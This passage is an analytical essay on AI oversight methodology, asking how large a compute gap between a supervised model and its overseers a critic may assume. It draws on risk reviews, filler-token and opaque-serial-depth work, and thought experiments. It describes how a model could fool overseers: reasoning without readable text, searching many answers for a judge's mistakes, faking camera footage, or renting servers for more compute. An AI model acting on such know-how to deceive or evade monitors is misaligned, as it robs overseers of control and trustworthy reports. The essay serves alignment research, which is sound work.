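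The human times are rough, because Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, would need. A time horizon also depends on knowledge and skill as well as computation. A person may take three minutes over a calculation that a computer finishes in a fraction of a second, so the 3.5 minutes don't correspond to any particular number of steps. The figure also doesn't measure how well the model could plan a deception without writing anything down, which may depend on quite different skills.

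In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt gave models some meaningless text, such as a list of numbers, before they had to answer. This raised Opus 4.5's score on a set of fairly easy competition problems from 45 to 51 percent. The model can do extra computation while processing the filler. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from it. Someone who tested Opus 4.5 only without filler would have underestimated what it could do without written reasoning.

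Filler tokens let a language model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A standard model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use results only from lower layers, at the same token or earlier ones, so no chain of dependent steps can be longer than the stack.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains how to calculate a limit on such chains. Researchers at Google DeepMind had defined *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through anything people can interpret, such as a written word. In a standard model with 100 layers, the path is about 100 layers long, because the model has to write a token before it can continue. If the model instead passed its internal state straight to the next step, it could build a path of 100,000 layers in a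 thousand steps.

This is an upper limit, unlike a test score, because it follows from how the model works and does not depend on the model's effort. But it limits only serial time, so the model may still do an enormous amount of computation in parallel within each layer. The written words also count as readable only if they mean what they appear to mean.

### What an average leaves out

The scores for judges and Guards are averages over many problems or games, but in a critic's failure story a single mistake may be enough. A judge that made no mistakes on the 120 problems in the logic test that Elasky and colleagues used could still have a true error rate of 2.5 percent, since a judge with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of answering all 120 correctly.

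Suppose a model can produce 100 different wrong answers, predict how the judge will react to each, and submit only one that will pass. If the judge has an independent 2.5 percent chance of accepting each wrong answer, there is a 92 percent chance that it would accept at least one of the 100. A low average error rate therefore gives little protection against a model that can search this widely for the judge's mistakes.

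Gaps also vary between tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five times as many of the logic problems as Gemini 3 Flash, but in other tasks a stronger model may have no advantage. Engels and colleagues tested models on a simple game in which two players take turns to raise a count by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 can always bring the count to 6, 11, 16 and then 21, whatever the opponent does. Even a model with unlimited computing power loses if it goes second against an opponent who knows this strategy. The models' scores stopped rising once they had found it.

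More computing power provably cannot help in this game. Most tasks that overseers care about have no known ceiling of this kind, so a test in which a stronger model gains nothing may show only that the tested models had not found a better method.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The argument's first step is that these models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Several later steps depend on this one. For example, Anthropic has seen no severe hidden misalignment, but that is evidence that there is none only if Anthropic would have noticed it. The report lists as a limitation that covert capabilities could be stronger than Anthropic believes.

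METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

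The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. METR had used similar reasoning a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). There, METR accepted that Opus 4 could in theory reason in misaligned ways without this showing up in evaluations, but thought it unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

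An argument that relies on a model's limited ability needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but tests mainly provide lower limits, by showing which tasks it can solve. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, need a better prompt or more computing time, or be failing on purpose.

Tests can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's August report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not, and concluded that doing so by testing alone would require more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on having seen the model misread subtle instructions and focus on poor measures of success, on trends from earlier models,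 and on some information from Anthropic.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive data that Anthropic had not made public. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

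## Should realistic gaps limit what the critic may assume?

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low mainly because of the models' limited abilities. A breaker under ARC's rules may ignore such limits. METR was assessing models that a company already had, whereas a breaker tests a training method that developers might keep using for years, on models that nobody has built yet. Researchers disagree about whether the breaker should still assume only realistic gaps in computing power.

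### Failures that come without warning

Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability may stop working before anyone has time to develop another. Methods that rely on AI being unable to outsmart people are especially at risk, because they may fail very quickly once AI surpasses people in a few key areas. Researchers may also find the failure hard to study, or get no clear sign of it, until the danger is close.

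Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a reason why there might be no sign. An AI may behave well up to some level of ability and badly above it, without having planned this. Suppose the SmartVault's AI needs to search a million plans to find one that stops a thief, and a billion to find one that fakes slightly better footage. With a budget of ten million plans, the AI always protects the diamond. An overseer who could read every step of its reasoning would find no thought of tampering, because the AI has never found a plan that involves it. If the developers then raise the budget to ten billion plans, the AI starts to tamper, although its objective has not changed.

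A good record at a small gap is therefore weak evidence about a large one. This is a strong reason to test schemes against models much bigger than today's, but not a reason to require a model of unlimited size. Overseers could stop in time if they could tell when the gap was nearing a known limit, but METR's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that they may not be able to tell from testing alone.

The Arbital entry also anticipates the complaint that this kind of foresight is too pessimistic and cut off from reality. A note at the end makes the more specific criticism that some of the predicted problems have no explicit model behind them, and that nobody has described the level of ability at which they would cause a catastrophe. Such a description would clarify what the problem is and help to show that it is serious. Similarly, a breaker who specifies the size of compute gap at which a scheme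 fails gives the builder a specific problem to work on.

### Simple cases and missing forecasts

Christiano's other reasons are practical. In *My research methodology*, he points out that thinking of one failure story is often easier than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, so researchers can try ideas faster. They can also work with toy cases, because a method meant to work everywhere must work there too. And they don't need to know what AI will look like in ten years, or how soon it will arrive.

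Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. His optimism came partly from theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. In *My research methodology*, he expected a failed search to leave some simple hard cases in which misalignment seems inevitable.

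Assuming that the builder has unlimited computing power can also show whether anyone understands a problem at all. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation of the game. A computer first beat the world champion in a match 47 years later. But in 1836, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, and a faster machine would not have helped someone who had never thought of searching through the moves. ARC's guess that an unlimited budget would still not solve the SmartVault problem suggests that the builder lacks an idea as well as computing power.

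Cryptographers assume the worst about what an attacker sees and tries, but they nearly always set a realistic limit on how long the attacker can compute. They routinely assume, for example, that an eavesdropper reads every message. Usually nobody does, but a code that is secure under this assumption is also secure when fewer people are listening, and its designers don't have to forecast how many there will be. If cryptographers didn't limit the eavesdropper's computing time, they would have to fall back on methods such as the one-time pad.

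### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, goes further than Christiano in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016). He asks developers to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the AI would then cause a catastrophe, they should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the AI is ever to have such power. A design passes if the AI stays harmless or fails safely, for example by pausing to ask its users.

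Assuming that the model is all-knowing goes much further than assuming it has unlimited computing power. An all-knowing model could also read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, so protections that rely on missing information would fail along with those that rely on hard computations.

Yudkowsky compares the test to NASA engineers discovering that a rare alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up the engines. Even if no such alignment were due for a century, they would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly, and fix it.

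The test changes how one would design an AI. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect any gain in its power that nobody has vetted and pause until someone approves it. Relying on programmers to notice unexpected gains and press a pause button works only if no gain happens faster than they can react. Likewise, a list of permitted kinds of plan is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the new options that come with greater ability stay off limits until the users add them. An AI that searches for a way around its security measures fails the test even if its developers are sure the search will find nothing. The SmartVault's AI also fails, since with unlimited power it could choose the best-looking footage.

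This test is hard to fault as advice about what an AI should be trying to do, but it is less useful for judging the overseers' checks. Developers train a neural network instead of writing its goals line by line, so they need a procedure for finding out whether the trained network would pass. An all-powerful model would defeat any such procedure, good or bad, so the test cannot help anyone choose between two of them.

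Yudkowsky allows estimates of an AI's real abilities in a second line of defence. If developers have designed an AI not to want unapproved contact with the outside world, they might also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The cage only has to work against realistic amounts of power. Yudkowsky objects to a design whose safety depends on such estimates from the start.

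### Who is working against the overseers?

Suppose a misaligned model has 100 ways to get a harmful plan past its overseers, and they block 99 of them. If the model can search through all 100, it will find the one that is left, so the overseers have gained very little. Now suppose that a training method produces a harmless model in 99 runs out of 100. A developer who runs it once has only a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful model, because nothing is searching for the bad run. Gradient descent is a procedure for reducing errors, not for finding dangerous models.

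A misaligned model will use whatever computing power it has, so a breaker can fairly assume that it finds anything its budget allows. But the size of that budget is more like the training run than the search for a plan, because nobody sets it to defeat the scheme. It depends on the supply and price of chips and on the developer's decisions, which people can estimate roughly. The exception is a model that can obtain more computing power for itself, for instance by renting servers.

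Hostile search therefore justifies pessimism about how a model uses a given amount of computation. A breaker who also assumes that the amount is arbitrarily large must rely on Christiano's reasons, that forecasts are unreliable and that simple cases are easier to think about.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) treats the two kinds of pessimism as one. It defends worst-case analysis with the example of Quicksort, a standard sorting method. Quicksort typically needs on the order of 20 million steps to sort a million items, but about a trillion for a few unlucky starting orders. Programmers accept this because unlucky orders are rare. The paper argues that they can't rely on rarity with advanced AI, because a misaligned system will look for the rare cases and turn "every deployment into a worst-case scenario". It adds that a more capable system can do more harm in a single failure, so the acceptable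 failure rate falls towards zero as capability grows.

The point about looking for rare cases is right, but the search takes computation, and how many a system finds depends on how much computation it has. Quicksort also has a simple defence against badly chosen starting orders. It sorts a list by repeatedly picking one item and dividing the others into those that come before it and those that come after it. If the picks are random, no starting order is reliably bad, because whoever chose the order couldn't have known what the picks would be. That defence works against an opponent with unlimited computing power, though not against an all-knowing one.

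### When every scheme fails

The most direct argument for a limit is that an unbounded model defeats so many schemes that researchers learn little from each failure. Suppose three schemes work up to gaps of 10, 1,000 and a billion. All three fail against an unbounded model, so a developer who has to use one of them can't tell from this test which to choose. Some checks, such as the checksum and rewinding protocols, survive, but they need a description of the task that nobody can yet write for the SmartVault.

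A similar argument concerns where researchers should put their effort. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − progress)),

and a project adds 0.1 to progress. If the chance was 50 percent, the project raises it by about 2.5 percentage points. If the chance was 1 percent or 99 percent, the project raises it by about 0.1 points, a twenty-fifth as much. On this reasoning, researchers should spend little time on gaps that present methods already handle, or on gaps that probably nothing can handle. The curve is only a convenient assumption, however. If everyone followed this advice, the neglected cases at either end might become the better choice. Work on an extreme case can also produce ideas that apply to easier ones.

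Critics also object that real networks don't look like the ones in the failure stories. A trained network has a fixed number of parameters and usually does a limited amount of work per answer, so it relies on approximations that take little computation. Christiano accepts this, but has not seen an alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part with a desirable property, such as a few neurons whose behaviour people can understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. Realism therefore helps a builder who needs to find one readable component, but makes the task harder if every component must be harmless. Pressure to save computation doesn't always help the builder either, because it favours deception whenever honest translation takes more steps.

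Overseers also benefit from progress in AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. An overseer with a fixed budget can therefore buy more checking every year. But the people who run the supervised model pay the same falling prices, so the gap narrows only if the overseer's budget grows faster than theirs or the price of checking falls faster than the price of the work being checked.

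### Five grades of caution

A reader's comment under *My research methodology* sets out five standards that a builder might apply before accepting a scheme:

1. **Naive alignment:** the builder can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. **Typical-case alignment:** the builder has tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case alignment:** the builder has tried hard and cannot think of any plausible failure.
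4. **Ordinary paranoia:** the builder cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** the builder can also write out an argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete and detailed premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the first grade, and the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, to reach the second. Christiano, whose method the comment places at the third grade, regarded the fifth as a later stopping point for the same work. After failing for some time to think of a failure story, researchers can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to prove that none exist. He expected experiments to take over from theory more and more as researchers went further in this direction.

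Measured gaps belong in the second grade, where likelihood counts. In the third and fourth, the breaker may assume gaps far larger than those measured, but even the fourth grade excludes a model with unbounded computing power, because no physical machine can carry out arbitrarily long computations. The fifth grade, the most demanding on the list, allows a builder to rely on a limit if the builder states it and defends it. For example, a builder may be able to show that the premise "The model can test fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ keys" is very likely to be true.

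### Stating the gap as a number

A breaker could report the largest gap at which a scheme still works, instead of just pass or fail. In the invented example, the penalty on running time favours honesty until the predictor reaches 10¹² nodes, so a developer with a predictor of 10¹⁰ nodes would know it had a factor of 100 to spare.

Christiano expects a finished scheme to depend on measured numbers anyway. A theoretical argument might show that the safe version of a training problem is harder by a limited factor, and experiments would then be needed to determine whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. He also notes that some measurements carry over easily to later models. If a 2021 model can do a task that the scheme needs, later models probably can too. Limits on ability do not carry over so easily. A 2021 model's failure to fool its overseers is only weak evidence that its successors will fail,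 so a builder who relies on that failure has to keep testing newer models.

Such limits are hard to establish even for one model. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming is a structured argument that a model cannot cause severe harm by deceiving its overseers. It relies partly on the model's lack of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own training and use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that one report cited for this supports the claim that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but does not settle how much it takes or how to measure it. The reviewers also noticed that the headline claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, although the argument deals only with harm through scheming. They called the case's reasoning about oversight plausible but "highly assumption-laden".

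A model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 needs less computation than its overseers have, so no useful limit on the gap would exclude it.

### Comparing the model with the overseer's own AI

Researchers who have copies of one model debate each other do not need to forecast the size of future models. The limit on what the critic may assume depends on how much computation the developer gives each copy, which overseers can check in the developer's records.

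The rule fails if the developer loses control of that decision. An agent that can rent servers may have far more computing power than is on record. The rule also gives no protection if the two copies share a goal, whatever the ratio of their computing power.

### A separate limit for each resource

A single ratio of computing power can leave out the resource that matters. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues for comparing AI chips by their memory and the speed of communication between chips, as well as by calculations per second. Two systems that do the same number of calculations per second can differ greatly in how well they run a large model.

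A breaker could accept separate limits in the same way, perhaps a model with a million times the overseer's parallel computation but only ten times its serial time. These limits would exclude a plan that needs a long chain of dependent steps, but allow a wide search for the overseer's mistakes. Some of them also have better support than a test score. For example, the limit on opaque serial depth holds regardless of the model's goals, though the developer would have to defend it again after changing the architecture.

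### An assumption with an expiry date

A builder can also defend a limit for a certain period only. How long it lasts depends on the scheme's tolerance, the gap today and how fast each side grows:

years left = log(tolerance / gap today) / log(model's yearly growth / overseer's yearly growth).

Suppose a scheme tolerates a 100-fold gap in the computation spent on each task, and the two sides start out equal. The world's total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). If the model's computation per task grows at that rate and the overseer's does not grow, the gap is 4.6-fold after one year, 21-fold after two and 97-fold after three, and it passes 100-fold about a week later. If the overseer's computation doubles every year, the gap grows only 2.3-fold a year and takes five and a half years to reach 100-fold.

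| Model's side each year | Overseer's side each year | Gap today | Years until the gap reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 4.6 | No growth | 1 | 3.0 |
| × 4.6 | × 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| × 4.6 | × 4.6 | 1 | Never |
| × 4.6 | No growth | 10 | 1.5 |
| × 4.6 | × 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| × 2.6 | No growth | 1 | 4.8 |

The last row uses Li's figure for growth in the chips' raw arithmetic over the same year. The choice between the two measures of computing power changes the answer by almost two years. The time a scheme lasts grows much more slowly than the gap it tolerates. If the overseer's computing power does not grow, a scheme that tolerates a gap of a million lasts nine years, only three times as long as one that tolerates a gap of 100.

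Real gaps may not follow these curves. The growth rate changes. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Growth in world capacity also may not give each task more computation. If capacity and the number of tasks both grow 4.6-fold, each task gets as much computation as before. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power that would make the most capable models more expensive to use, while smaller and cheaper models quickly catch up with today's best. An overseer using cheap models might then gain on a supervised model whose owner cannot afford to run it for longer.

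The gap can also jump. A developer that ran a task on a thousandth of its chips could move it to a tenth of them overnight, using up the 100-fold margin without buying more chips. A new algorithm could have the same effect if it let the model do in a million steps what used to take a hundred million.

A builder could therefore tie the end of an assumption to something overseers can observe, such as the amount of computation the developer allots to a single task, which is a better trigger than a calendar date. The builder could also estimate the gap again whenever a new model or a faster method appears. Someone also needs the authority to stop using the scheme when the limit is reached, even though the developer may then have a more capable model ready and no replacement for the scheme.
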